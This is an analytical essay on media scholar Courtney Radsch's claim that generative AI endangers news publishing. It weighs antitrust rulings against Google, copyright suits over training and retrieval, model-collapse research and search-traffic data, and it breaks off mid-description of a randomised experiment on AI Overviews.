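# Courtney Radsch on generative AI as an existential threat to news publishers

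## Radsch and the news business before AI answers

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound after learning patterns from a very large body of existing work, including journalism. Since 2024 Courtney C. Radsch, a journalist and media-policy scholar in Washington, has argued that the technology could ruin the news publishing business. Radsch says that AI companies copy reporting without paying for it and use it in products that answer readers' questions, so fewer people visit the sites that paid for the reporting. In *AI and the Future of Independent Journalism*, Radsch (2026) calls AI "a potentially existential threat to journalism" and blames "predatory business practices and failed public policy".

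Radsch blames a few companies' takeover of online advertising for earlier harm to news publishers, and she thinks governments could have prevented it. She sees generative AI as a similar threat, so her argument starts with the state of the news business before chatbots.

### Radsch and the Open Markets Institute

Radsch directs a research centre at the Open Markets Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against monopoly. The centre opened in 2019 as the Center for Journalism and Liberty and is now the Center for Media and Digital Governance. The institute's archive page *Posts tagged may 2026* (2026) dates the change to May 2026, though the old name still appeared in some of Radsch's bylines after that. Radsch said in the institute's announcement, *The Center for Journalism & Liberty Is Now*, that the threat used to be platforms capturing journalism's revenue and audiences, and that it now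 extends to cloud computing, AI development and satellite communications.

The Open Markets Institute's work can fairly be called campaigning. Its *Press Releases* page lists a letter, signed by more than 70 organisations and individuals, urging the European Commission to reject Google's proposed remedies in an advertising case. It also lists a court brief arguing that Ohio may treat Google Search as a common carrier, the legal status of railroads and telegraphs. The institute takes no corporate money and relies on foundations and individual donors, according to its *Help Support the Center for Media and Digital Governance*. Radsch is thus a party to the dispute as well as a scholar of it, and sometimes writes about regulatory decisions that the centre lobbied for.

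Before this job, Radsch reported from the US and the Middle East, worked on freedom of expression in the Arab region for UNESCO, and led advocacy at the Committee to Protect Journalists, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Courtney C. Radsch*. Radsch also sits on the board of Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication that carries articles by Radsch and colleagues from the centre. Brookings, the Washington think tank, lists Radsch as a nonresident fellow in its Center for Technology Innovation. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all fund Brookings, which disclosed this beneath Radsch's 2024 article attacking them.

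### How a news site earns money

*Can journalism survive AI?* (Brookings, 2024) lists four kinds of income for news publishers: advertising, subscriptions, licensing and affiliate payments. Affiliate payments are commissions that shops pay when a reader follows a link and buys something.

Advertising is the source of revenue that depends most directly on visits. When a reader opens a page, the site offers its ad spaces for sale, usually in an automated auction that takes a fraction of a second. If a hypothetical site gets a million page views a month, shows three ads on each page, and charges advertisers $5 per thousand ads, they spend $15,000 a month. If the companies that run the auction keep a third, the publisher gets $10,000. Losing half the visits would halve that sum. Even if the site kept all its readers, halving the price of an ad would have the same effect, and a larger cut for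 the auction companies would also reduce the publisher's revenue.

Subscriptions depend indirectly on visits, because few people pay for a newspaper they have never read. Readers come for one article, return for others and reach a limit on free reading, and a small share of them then subscribe. In *UK Regulator Staunches Google's AI Content Grab*, Radsch (2026) argues that without clicks from search, a publisher cannot easily sell subscriptions or memberships, or make its name known. Existing subscribers can still go straight to the site, so subscription income should fall more slowly than advertising income when search visits decline.

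Licensing means selling another organisation the right to reuse articles. This source of income depends least on visits. Visits still matter, because buyers pay partly for a title that readers know and trust, and income from visits helps to fund the newsroom that produces the articles. But a publisher could in principle license its work with few visitors, so licensing is the natural place to look for money if visits disappear. Radsch wants AI companies to pay for licences.

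Many visits to news sites come from links on other companies' services, such as Google search results and Facebook posts. Publishers call these visits referral traffic. The companies that run these services can raise or lower that traffic without asking the publishers.

### More readers, less money

In the Brookings article, Radsch starts from figures showing that the news industry was shrinking long before AI could summarise the news. Over nearly two decades, a third of US newspapers closed and two-thirds of newspaper journalists' jobs disappeared. In 2023, the news industry cut 2,700 jobs, and an average of 2.5 newspapers closed each week.

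Over a decade, traffic to the top 46 news sites rose 43% while their revenue fell 56%, so revenue per unit of traffic dropped by about 69%. Traffic alone did not secure income, and any explanation of the decline has to account for why each visit brought publishers less revenue.

Radsch does not name the 46 sites or say whether the revenue includes print. If it does, much of the fall may come from lost print advertising and sales, and we could learn little from it about what an online visit was worth. The figures also complicate the later argument about AI. If visits had already lost most of their value, losing them costs a publisher less than it would have ten years earlier. But a newsroom with thin margins is less able to absorb any loss.

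Radsch attributes the gap to control of the advertising market. In *AI and the Future of Independent Journalism*, Radsch points out that newspapers and magazines benefited from the early web. They attracted readers online and gained new advertisers through automated ad auctions, which DoubleClick pioneered in the mid-1990s. A local paper or a lone blogger with no sales staff could sell a banner ad to a national brand. Small publishers gained the most because they had lacked the expertise to sell digital ads themselves.

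In Radsch's account, Google then gained control of the ad auctions and passed on less of the money. Google bought DoubleClick in 2008 and then assembled what the trade calls the ad tech stack. An advertiser sets a budget in a buying tool, and a publisher runs an ad server, which tracks the empty spaces on its pages and picks an ad for each. Between them, an exchange collects bids and runs the auction. Google owned a major product at each point: AdWords for advertisers, DFP for publishers, and the AdX exchange. Radsch also complains that Google used personal data from its search and mail services to steer advertisers away from news sites and towards its own properties, such as YouTube.

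Radsch's figures for Google's dominance are less consistent than her account of it. *The Must-Carry Solution for the Media's Google Problem*, from August 2024, puts Google and Meta's combined share of the ad-tech market at 70%. A footnote in the 2026 paper puts Google's share alone at more than 90% of "all digital advertising" and attributes the figure to the Justice Department. The two figures cannot describe the same market, and the court rulings are better evidence of Google's dominance.

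### What the courts have decided

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over advertising technology in 2023. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly. Karina Montoya (2026), Radsch's colleague at the centre, summarises the court's main findings in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. Google had unlawfully tied its exchange to its ad server and written auction rules that favoured its own business. One of these rules, "Last Look", let Google's exchange see the best rival bid before it made its own. Google also overcharged publishers for connecting them to advertisers and took away much of their control over the price of their ad space.

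The remedy disappointed both of them. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that Brinkema refused to break up the business on 2 September 2026. The government had wanted Google to sell AdX. Google argued that a break-up would endanger a system that handles 55 million requests a second and that publishers depend on for income. Brinkema thought a sale too complex, noted that no buyer had committed, and held that rules on conduct could achieve the same result.

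Those rules require connections between Google's tools and Prebid, an open-source system for real-time bidding, as well as data sharing, and they ban bidding that favours Google's own products (Department of Justice, 2026). Publishers who use Google's ad server will no longer have to go through Google's exchange to reach AdWords advertisers. The department calls this substantial relief. Montoya calls it a good first step but doubts that it will end the monopoly, because the order runs for six years instead of the fifteen the government requested, and Brinkema rejected nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation. In *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, written for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, Lisa Macpherson (2026) expects Google's control to continue.

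The case isn't over. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Brinkema's order set a 30-day deadline for a final judgment. By late October, Google's appeal was affecting a separate lawsuit against the company in New York, brought by the newspaper company Gannett, the Daily Mail and a class of website publishers. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that they asked the judge not to postpone their trial because of the appeal. Their suit may matter more to newsrooms than the government's, since the government did not seek compensation for publishers' losses.

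In the other ruling, in August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta in Washington found that Google had kept an illegal monopoly in search, partly through deals that made it the default search engine on browsers and phones. In September 2025 Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google must share some search data with rivals and may not sign exclusive deals, but it can keep paying to be the default, as AdExchanger's *Judge Mehta's Remedies For Google's Search Monopoly Won't Cure What Ails Publishers* explains. Both sides have appealed. The government wants tighter limits on Google's payments to Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding. Together they asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, as Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For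 Search Appeal* reports.

The search ruling is the weaker support for Radsch's argument. The trial dealt mainly with harm to rival search engines, and Radsch acknowledged in August 2024 that Mehta had not specifically addressed journalism. The ruling is indirectly relevant because a company with around 90% of searches has great power over who finds a news story.

Both judges treated AI as a reason for milder remedies against Google. Mehta took account of competition from AI search companies, and Brinkema, by Montoya's account, considered that AI might disrupt the market for ads on websites. Radsch, by contrast, concludes that AI gives dominant companies another way to extend their position.

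### The explanation Radsch rejects

Radsch contrasts all this with what the 2026 paper calls the conventional wisdom that the web, smartphones, social media and targeted advertising made the old news business obsolete, and that no one in particular is to blame.

That view has better evidence than Radsch allows, as classified advertising shows. For decades people paid their local newspaper to list a job, a flat or a used car, because the paper was how to reach everyone in town. Websites such as Craigslist then offered a better product, with a search box, no space limit and no charge for most listings. The money newspapers lost had never passed through an ad exchange, so no ruling against Google would have brought it back.

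Ordinary advertising had a similar problem. Newspaper ad space was scarce because a town had only one or two papers, each with a limited number of pages. On the web, a local paper competes with millions of other sites for the same advertiser, so ad prices would probably have fallen no matter who owned the ad auctions. Falling prices would also produce the pattern in Radsch's figures, in which traffic rose and revenue fell.

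Radsch reports that advertising revenue fell by more than half between 2002, when Google News launched, and 2020. Google did not own DoubleClick for the first six of those years, so its control of the ad tech stack could not have caused the early decline.

Radsch can reply that if digital technology itself had been fatal, the early web should have hurt publishers, but it brought many of them new advertising. The Virginia ruling also found that Google overcharged them. The two explanations mostly concern different revenue. New technology took away classified ads and made ad space cheap, and Google then took more of the remaining revenue than it could have in a competitive market. No court has determined how much of the overall decline each caused, so Radsch's explanation accounts for a real but unknown share of it.

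The disagreement matters for AI policy. If technology alone did the damage to publishers, governments can do little about AI. But if market rules did a good part of it, different rules might turn out better for publishers this time.

### How an AI system uses a news story

An AI company can use an article in two ways, and each harms the publisher differently. Suppose a weekly paper sends a reporter to a council meeting. The council votes four to three to close the town's swimming pool in March, and the paper puts the story online that night.

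Within days, a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their content, may have copied the story. The newspaper can post a file, robots.txt, that lists what crawlers may copy, but compliance is voluntary, as Radsch notes in the 2024 Brookings article. She cites a survey of 1,159 publishers in which more than half had asked AI crawlers to stop.

One use of the copy is to train a model. The company adds the pool story to billions of other words. At each point in this text, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually comes next a little more likely. A single local story changes those numbers only slightly, so the finished model may well get this vote wrong even though it will write fluently about council votes in general. If training ended before the meeting,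 the model contains nothing about the vote.

Retrieval happens when somebody asks a question. In February a resident asks a chatbot whether the pool is closing. The system searches for current documents, finds the paper's story, and gives the text to the model along with the question, and the model uses it to write a reply. The answer can now be correct and up to date, but only because one reporter spent an evening in the council chamber. It may include a link to the paper, but the resident only wanted to know about the pool and has little reason to follow it.

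Training uses a news story to build a model long before a reader asks about it, and the publisher mainly loses an unpaid licence fee. Retrieval can use the story each time someone asks a question, when that person might otherwise have visited the site, seen the ads and perhaps subscribed. A training licence, even a generous one, would therefore not replace those visits.

The resident may get an AI answer without looking for a chatbot, because Google places an AI Overview, a summary written by its AI, above the ordinary links on many results pages. According to Radsch, the same crawler copies pages for both those summaries and ordinary search. A paper that blocked it to protect the pool story would also disappear from the search results and lose the referral traffic it was trying to keep.

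## 2024: The argument that AI companies take journalism and depend on it

In debates about AI, "existential risk" usually means a danger to humanity's survival. Radsch means something narrower, and what she thinks is in danger varies from text to text.

Radsch (2024) published *The AI Act and the Existential Risk Facing Journalism* twelve days after the European Parliament passed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Radsch saw a risk to "the viability of journalism" and argued that lawmakers should care because democracy depends on journalism. Radsch welcomed the Act's requirement that companies publish information about their training content, but feared that the harm would be irreversible by the time the law took full effect.

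By July 2025 Radsch was applying the claim to novelists and artists as well as reporters. In *Cloudflare Wades into the Battle Over AI Consent and Compensation*, she writes of "an existential threat to those who provide the content" that makes the internet valuable (Radsch, 2025). She says publishers and creators had long argued this, and thinks new figures on crawling support it. The May 2026 paper returns to journalism and adds the word "potentially". In the same paper she warns that the AI industry is itself in danger, because a flood of machine-made text threatens "the very foundation of the AI paradigm", a line she first used in October 2024.

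Radsch therefore predicts that AI companies could ruin journalism by taking its work, and that their own products will suffer if they do. She does not say how much damage would bear out either prediction. Journalism could be said to have survived in a country with a few prosperous national titles and no local reporters, though Radsch's concern for small papers suggests that she would call this a failure.

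### What the training data prove

The evidence that AI companies take journalism starts with C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a filtered copy of part of the web that Google developers used for training. In the Brookings article, Radsch says that news sites make up half of the top ten sources in a Google dataset and nearly half of the top 25 in C4. The News/Media Alliance (2023), the US publishers' trade body, identifies the Google dataset as C4 in its *AI White Paper with Technical Analysis*, so both figures describe the same dataset and count as one piece of evidence.

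A list of top sites is also little guide to volume, because C4 draws on millions of sites. In *What Is the Value of Journalism to AI?*, a brief from May 2024, Radsch gives the more useful figure that news and media account for 13% of the data, ranking third among categories. The News/Media Alliance compared the curated datasets behind popular models with Common Crawl, a general copy of the web, and found that they over-represented publishers' content by a factor of 5 to almost 100. This suggests developers valued news more than ordinary web text. However, the Alliance is a trade body with an interest in a high number, and publishers' content could still be a small part of the curated datasets if its share of Common Crawl was tiny.

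Radsch's evidence on paywalls is weaker. She says that models contain text meant only for subscribers, and points out that the Los Angeles Times, which has a paywall, is among the top sites in the data. But newspapers with paywalls also have free pages. Her other example is a ChatGPT feature, built with Microsoft's Bing, that the companies suspended in 2023 because people were using it to get around paywalls. That feature retrieved pages live, so it isn't evidence of what the model was trained on. The New York Times
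 provides better evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which includes ChatGPT output that copies large parts of its articles. JSK Fellowships' *Theft Not Fair Use* reproduces some of this output side by side with the originals. A model can hardly repeat long passages word for word without having trained on them.

There is also good evidence that some companies ignore publishers' instructions. In 2024, Wired reporters documented that Perplexity, an AI search company, was copying their site and others in violation of robots.txt and the sites' terms of service. Forbes accused Perplexity of turning one of its scoops into an article, a podcast and a YouTube video, which ranked above the original in search. In September 2026 the Seattle Times and Newsday sued Microsoft and OpenAI, according to GeekWire's *Seattle Times sues Microsoft and OpenAI*. The newspapers allege that the companies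 copied hundreds of thousands of articles and bypassed paywalls to do it, but no court has yet tested the claim.

Readers often cannot tell where an AI model's answer came from. Taylor Owen and Aengus Bridgman of McGill University tested four major AI models on current Canadian news. The models' answers showed a good deal of knowledge about it, but 82% of those that involved a web search named no source, according to Local News Initiative's *Researchers document AI firms' pilfering of news sites* (2026).

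This evidence proves that AI companies used journalism on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much publishers lost or whether the copying was illegal. The unpaid licence fee may be small for one newspaper among millions of sites, and only traffic data can measure the lost visits.

### Whether training is fair use

The US doctrine of fair use permits some copying of copyrighted work without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies argue that training extracts patterns from articles to build something new and doesn't republish them. They also argue that the copying is necessary. Anthropic has said that today's general-purpose AI tools could not exist if companies needed licences for the copyrighted text. Radsch replies that accepting this argument means favouring the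 AI companies' business model over journalism's, and she is right that needing something doesn't entitle a company to have it for free.

The case law is mixed. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in suits by book authors. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use, though its collection of pirated books was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm, but wrote that such training would often be illegal because a model can flood the market with competing works. Lawyers call this market dilution. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

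News publishers are waiting for Judge Sidney Stein in New York to rule in their combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers say the companies infringed their rights in 10.8 million works, and both companies want him to rule without a trial that their use was fair. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that several of the outside briefs argue against market dilution. The Justice Department has told the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers contest retrieval as well as training in a 76-page reply. Retrieval is probably their stronger argument, because an AI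 answer can replace an article on the day the article appears.

Radsch hopes the new market in AI licences will help publishers in court. If they can sell their text to AI companies, copying it without paying damages a real market. But both California judges refused to count lost training fees as harm. Chhabria thought the reasoning was circular, because a copyright owner can always claim a lost fee for the disputed use.

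In an interview in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Radsch said that many in the industry expect to lose claims over training and want to concentrate on retrieval. She thinks they would be giving up too much. Retrieval depends on a trained model, so in her view each answer could be a new infringement, which would let publishers sue after the three-year limit would otherwise have run out. That is a bold reading of the law, because running a model is not obviously the same act as copying the articles it learned from.

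### The claim that AI will run short of human text

Radsch thought publishers had a source of bargaining power even if the courts favoured AI companies. In *AI Needs Us More Than We Need It*, which the Washington Monthly published in October 2024, she argues that models need huge amounts of good human writing and that the supply is running out. An audit of 14,000 web domains commonly used for training had found a clear rise in restrictions on crawlers within a year. Companies were turning to synthetic data, which is text that AI systems write to train other AI systems. Radsch compares this to making photocopies of photocopies, because the models drift from reality and may eventually collapse. AI companies would therefore have to pay people to keep writing, and she proposes a "grand bargain" on those terms.

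Research supports Radsch's warning of a shortage. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), forecast that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Radsch's "next couple of years" is the early end of that range. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also describes computing power growing faster than the supply of good human text. But Villalobos and colleagues thought that synthetic data and more efficient training might keep progress going, which weakens Radsch's argument that AI companies depend on journalism.

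Her collapse claim relies on *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process. Performance fell, and by the fifth generation a prompt about medieval church towers led to text about something translated into more than 100 languages.

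When models are trained on text written by other models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and a model writes a thousand new documents, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on those documents cannot learn the fact, and neither can its successors. Over many rounds, the text becomes less varied. This is a concern for local news, because few documents mention something like a council vote in a small town.

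The same researchers also ran a version that kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, and performance degraded only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this difference in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, published in April 2024, six months before Radsch's article. They trained small language models on a collection of short children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and used it to train a fresh model. When they replaced the old stories with the new ones, errors rose with each round. When they instead kept all the earlier stories and added the new ones, errors stayed level or fell, even though the original stories made up only a fifth of the data by the fifth round.

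They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the second round adds a quarter as much error as the first and the third adds a ninth, so the total never passes about 1.64 times the first round's error. This limit depends on keeping the original data in the mix. When the researchers used ever larger datasets made only of synthetic text, the error grew slowly but without limit.

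The experiment's largest language model had only 125 million parameters, far fewer than current models have, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so no human text was involved. Accumulating data slowed the decline of one type of image generator but didn't stop it. Still, replacing old data with generated data is a less realistic assumption than accumulating both, because old web pages stay online when new ones appear. Aaron Snoswell, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, makes the same point in arguing that fears of catastrophic collapse may be overstated.

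Later work at larger scale suggests that the kind of synthetic text matters. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than a thousand models at Meta. Models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Textbooks that an AI wrote from scratch worked less well, and some mixtures containing them showed the patterns that collapse theory predicts. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI rewrites of human documents are now a standard ingredient of training data. In its tests, a model trained on rewrites could even outperform the model that wrote them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on AI text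 degrades quality like photocopying a photocopy.

Radsch repeated the collapse warning in May 2026, though by then it had a poor record as a forecast. Models became far more capable in mathematics, software and science between 2024 and late 2026, even as AI text spread across the web and companies deliberately trained on more of it. Collapse remains possible if developers train models carelessly, but they have an obvious reason to avoid doing so.

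The dependence claim is still partly right. Rewriting requires existing text, and Roberts and colleagues took their human text only from web archives dated before 2023 to exclude machine-written pages, which shows that researchers still value human writing. But this gives publishers little leverage, because AI companies already have copies of the old text. If a newspaper closed tomorrow, its archive would remain in C4. AI companies also don't need any particular newspaper's writing, even if they need human writing in general.

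### Why current events are different

Radsch also argues that no amount of synthetic text can replace a reporter at last night's council meeting, which is a much stronger argument than the one about collapse. She recalls that ChatGPT at first had no information about events after 2021, and that companies added retrieval to address this. Perplexity's chief executive has called the economic value of quality journalism "very high", though the company was paying publishers nothing at the time.

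Muck Rack, which sells public relations software, found that AI models cited journalism 49% of the time when users asked about recent information, according to CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025). The rest of the time they used other sources, such as official sites or company pages. Some current facts are available without journalists, as when a sports league publishes its own scores. Journalism is most necessary for information that officials would rather not disclose and for events that only a reporter attended.

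Even there, AI companies' need for reporting doesn't give leverage to the newspaper that did it, because copyright doesn't protect facts. If the newspaper blocks crawlers and a rival site rewrites its story, the AI system can use the rewrite. Radsch also cites data from Miso.ai, a start-up whose search product draws 80% of its answers from material more than 30 days old. She takes this as a sign that archives are valuable. They may be, but it also means that much of the demand is for text AI companies have had time to copy. Publishers have the most leverage from news that is still exclusive.

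### Democracy and the blocking dilemma

Radsch argues that the business dispute matters because it affects what voters can find out. Publishers that lose revenue employ fewer reporters. Those that survive put more of their work behind paywalls, which turns good information into what the May 2026 paper calls "a luxury good". Propaganda and machine-generated text stay free, so they make up more of what people and AI systems can access. She cites an investigation by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, which found that ten leading chatbots tended to repeat false stories, including Russian propaganda.

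Some of the numbers behind this argument now look inaccurate. In the 2024 brief, Radsch cited a Europol estimate that AI would generate more than 90% of internet content by 2026. Her 2026 paper cites a study that puts the share at just over 50% of English-language content, which would still be an enormous change in a few years.

The argument's first step, that losing reporters harms self-government, has solid support. In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy studied what happened to US local governments after a newspaper closed. The governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, or $50,000 to $110,000 a year on $100 million of debt. Government wages and deficits also rose, which fits the idea that officials spend more freely when nobody is watching. These closures came before generative AI, so the study measures the effects of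 losing a newspaper but can't show whether AI causes newspapers to close.

McClatchy, a debt-laden US newspaper chain, shows how the loss might happen now. It laid off more than 90 journalists in 2026, and in November its executives told staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business and that they would rebuild the company around AI. Union reporters say the change leaves cities such as Tacoma, Washington, with nobody covering local government, according to Newsjunkie's *The Week of November 16, 2026* (2026).

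In the May 2024 brief, Radsch argued that withdrawing news from AI systems would increase errors and make propaganda more prominent, since training sets already included outlets such as Russia's state broadcaster RT. Publishers that block crawlers to protect themselves could therefore cause chatbots to misinform people who ask about the news.

AI answers were poor enough to make this a serious worry. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries check about 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% contained major inaccuracies. The journalists worked for organisations with a stake in the outcome, and the AI companies have since replaced the models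 that were tested.

But the study doesn't show that blocking causes the errors. For an earlier test of its own, the BBC lifted its blocks so that the assistants could read its site. Its journalists still found significant problems in 51% of the answers, so access to good reporting evidently wasn't enough to prevent them. Blocking could still make answers worse, but measuring that would require asking the same system the same questions with and without access to the news sites.

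Blocking has other drawbacks. In *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, published by Tech Policy Press, a critic warns that big publishers will license their work while small sites vanish from the datasets and much of the academic research that relies on open crawling disappears. Radsch also worries about small publishers, but she welcomed Cloudflare's decision in July 2025 to block AI crawlers by default for new customers. The company handles about a fifth of web traffic. She sees blocking as a way to make AI companies pay for access, after which their answers could use the reporting again.

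## 2024 to 2026: Lost search traffic and how much of it AI answers explain

In March 2024, two months before Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States, Radsch warned that AI would speed up the rise of zero-click searches, in which the user opens none of the sites listed. The Brookings article cites a 2022 study as showing that half of "Google generative AI searches" ended this way. That cannot be right, because Google Search had no generative AI answers in 2022. Radsch's May 2024 brief gives the same figure for all Google searches, which is closer to what the study found.

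Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, ran the study on 20,000 US users in May 2022. Its *Zero-Click Searches Are on the Rise* (2022) says that 57% of users on phones and 53% on desktop computers clicked neither an ordinary result nor an ad. Those figures include people who reworded their search or switched to Google Images. Semrush's *Zero-Clicks Study* (2022) puts the zero-click share without them at 25.6% on desktop and 17.3% on phones. Radsch's 2026 paper cites this study again to support the claim that AI summaries stop people from clicking, though it predates the summaries by two years.

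The forecast has held up. Searchlab (2026) cites estimates from the research firm SparkToro that 49% of US Google searches ended without a click in 2019, about 60% in 2024 and 68% in the first four months of 2026. The last two figures come from different panels of users, so the size of the recent jump is uncertain. The share was also rising for years before Google had AI answers.

Radsch's argument also requires that fewer clicks lead to fewer ad views and fewer new subscribers, and that publishers lose enough income to cut reporters. These effects may not follow. A newspaper loses no income when a search ends on Google if the user only wanted a cinema's opening hours, and a publisher may find other ways to reach readers.

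### The figures Radsch used later

In July 2025 Radsch cited Cloudflare's data on how many pages each company's crawlers copy for every visitor the company sends back. The ratio was 1,700 to 1 for OpenAI and 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic. For Google it was 14 to 1, up from 6 to 1 six months earlier and 2 to 1 a decade before.

These crawl-to-referral ratios measure how one-sided the exchange is, not how many visits a site has lost. If a company copies 1,000 of a newspaper's pages in a month and sends it 10 readers, the ratio is 100 to 1. If it copies 2,000 pages the next month and still sends 10 readers, the ratio doubles, but the newspaper has lost no readers. A company may have a very high ratio simply because it crawls heavily for training and has few users looking for news.

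Google's ratio is more relevant, because publishers had many visits from Google to lose. If Google's crawling had stayed constant, the ratio's rise from 6 to 14 would mean referrals fell 57% in six months. Chartbeat, whose software many news sites use to count readers, recorded a 33% fall over the year to November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The two figures cover different sites, since Cloudflare's customers include many that aren't news publishers, but the gap suggests that Google was also crawling more pages.

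In the May 2026 paper, Radsch adds that AI search tools send publishers 96% less referral traffic than Google search does. The figure comes from TollBit, a marketplace where publishers sell AI companies access to their content. Columbia Journalism Review describes it as a comparison of click-through from AI search bots with click-through from Google. By that figure, when readers move from Google to a chatbot, a publisher keeps about four of every hundred clicks it used to get from them. The figure doesn't measure how many readers have moved. Chatbots have not made up for lost search visits. Search Engine Land's *Small publisher search traffic fell 60% over two years* reports that referrals from ChatGPT rose 200% in a year but were still under 1% of publishers' traffic.

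Cloudflare and TollBit both sell publishers tools for controlling AI crawlers or charging them, so they benefit when publishers are alarmed. They also see traffic that few independent researchers can see. Nothing suggests that their numbers are false, but it is a mistake to read them as a measure of lost visits.

Radsch's other main figure is a 40% fall in traffic at HuffPost and Business Insider after AI Overviews arrived. She says the publishers reported it, but the NPR story she cites, which also ran as Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025), credits Similarweb, a firm that estimates websites' traffic from outside. The figures cover all traffic to each site over one year, and NPR warns that many factors affect traffic. NPR's radio version, reproduced in KUNM's *What is 'Google Zero' and what could it mean for the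 web?* (2025), put the drop at half for both sites, so the estimates are rough at best. Business Insider's decline may also have started before AI Overviews. Its search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to Alta Journal, and AI Overviews were available for only the last of those three years.

Two other claims in the 2026 paper are weaker. The first is about the Washington Post. Radsch quotes an answer from Google's AI, which said that the Post's search traffic had fallen nearly 50% in three years and that this contributed to layoffs of about 30% of its newsroom staff. She gives no other source for these numbers. An AI answer is poor evidence, especially in a paper that warns that AI can be unreliable. Even if the numbers are correct, the three years began before AI Overviews, and the same answer lists a drop in subscribers as another cause of the layoffs.

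Radsch also writes that up to 20% of publishers' annual web revenue goes to costs that AI bots create, but her footnote refers to a study in which scraping raised operating costs by 20%. If a site earns $1 million a year and spends $100,000 on running its servers, a 20% increase in that bill would cost it $20,000, or 2% of its revenue.

### What happens to clicks when a summary appears

Independent researchers have measured the effect of AI Overviews more directly. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed 68,879 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who let the centre record their browsing. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to results pages without an AI summary. On pages with one, they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source inside the summary on 1%.

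In her 2024 brief, Radsch argued that AI search would send publishers too little traffic, because users of Miso.ai's answer product clicked through only 10 to 15% of the time. Given the 15% figure, that rate is not obviously worse than ordinary Google search's.

Pew's click rates allow a rough estimate of the loss. Without any summaries, 1,000 searches would produce 150 clicks on ordinary results. In Pew's data, summaries appeared on 18% of searches. The 820 searches without one would produce 123 clicks and the 180 with one about 14, for a total of about 137, or 8% fewer. If summaries appeared on half of searches, the total would be 75 plus 40, or 115 clicks, about 23% fewer. Counting the few clicks on links inside summaries would reduce the losses to about 7% and 20%.

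This calculation assumes that the summaries caused the whole difference between 15% and 8%, which Pew's data cannot establish. Summaries appeared on 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but on only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who searches for a shop by name will click through to its website regardless of what else is on the page, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may read the answer in the preview of an ordinary result and leave. Some of the difference therefore probably comes from what people were searching for. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so it may have misclassified some.

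A randomised experiment avoids this problem. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the US to install a Chrome extension on their computers for two weeks. One randomly chosen group saw Google as usual. For another, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space, which hardly anyone noticed. Because people were assigned at random, the two groups should have been asking similar questions.

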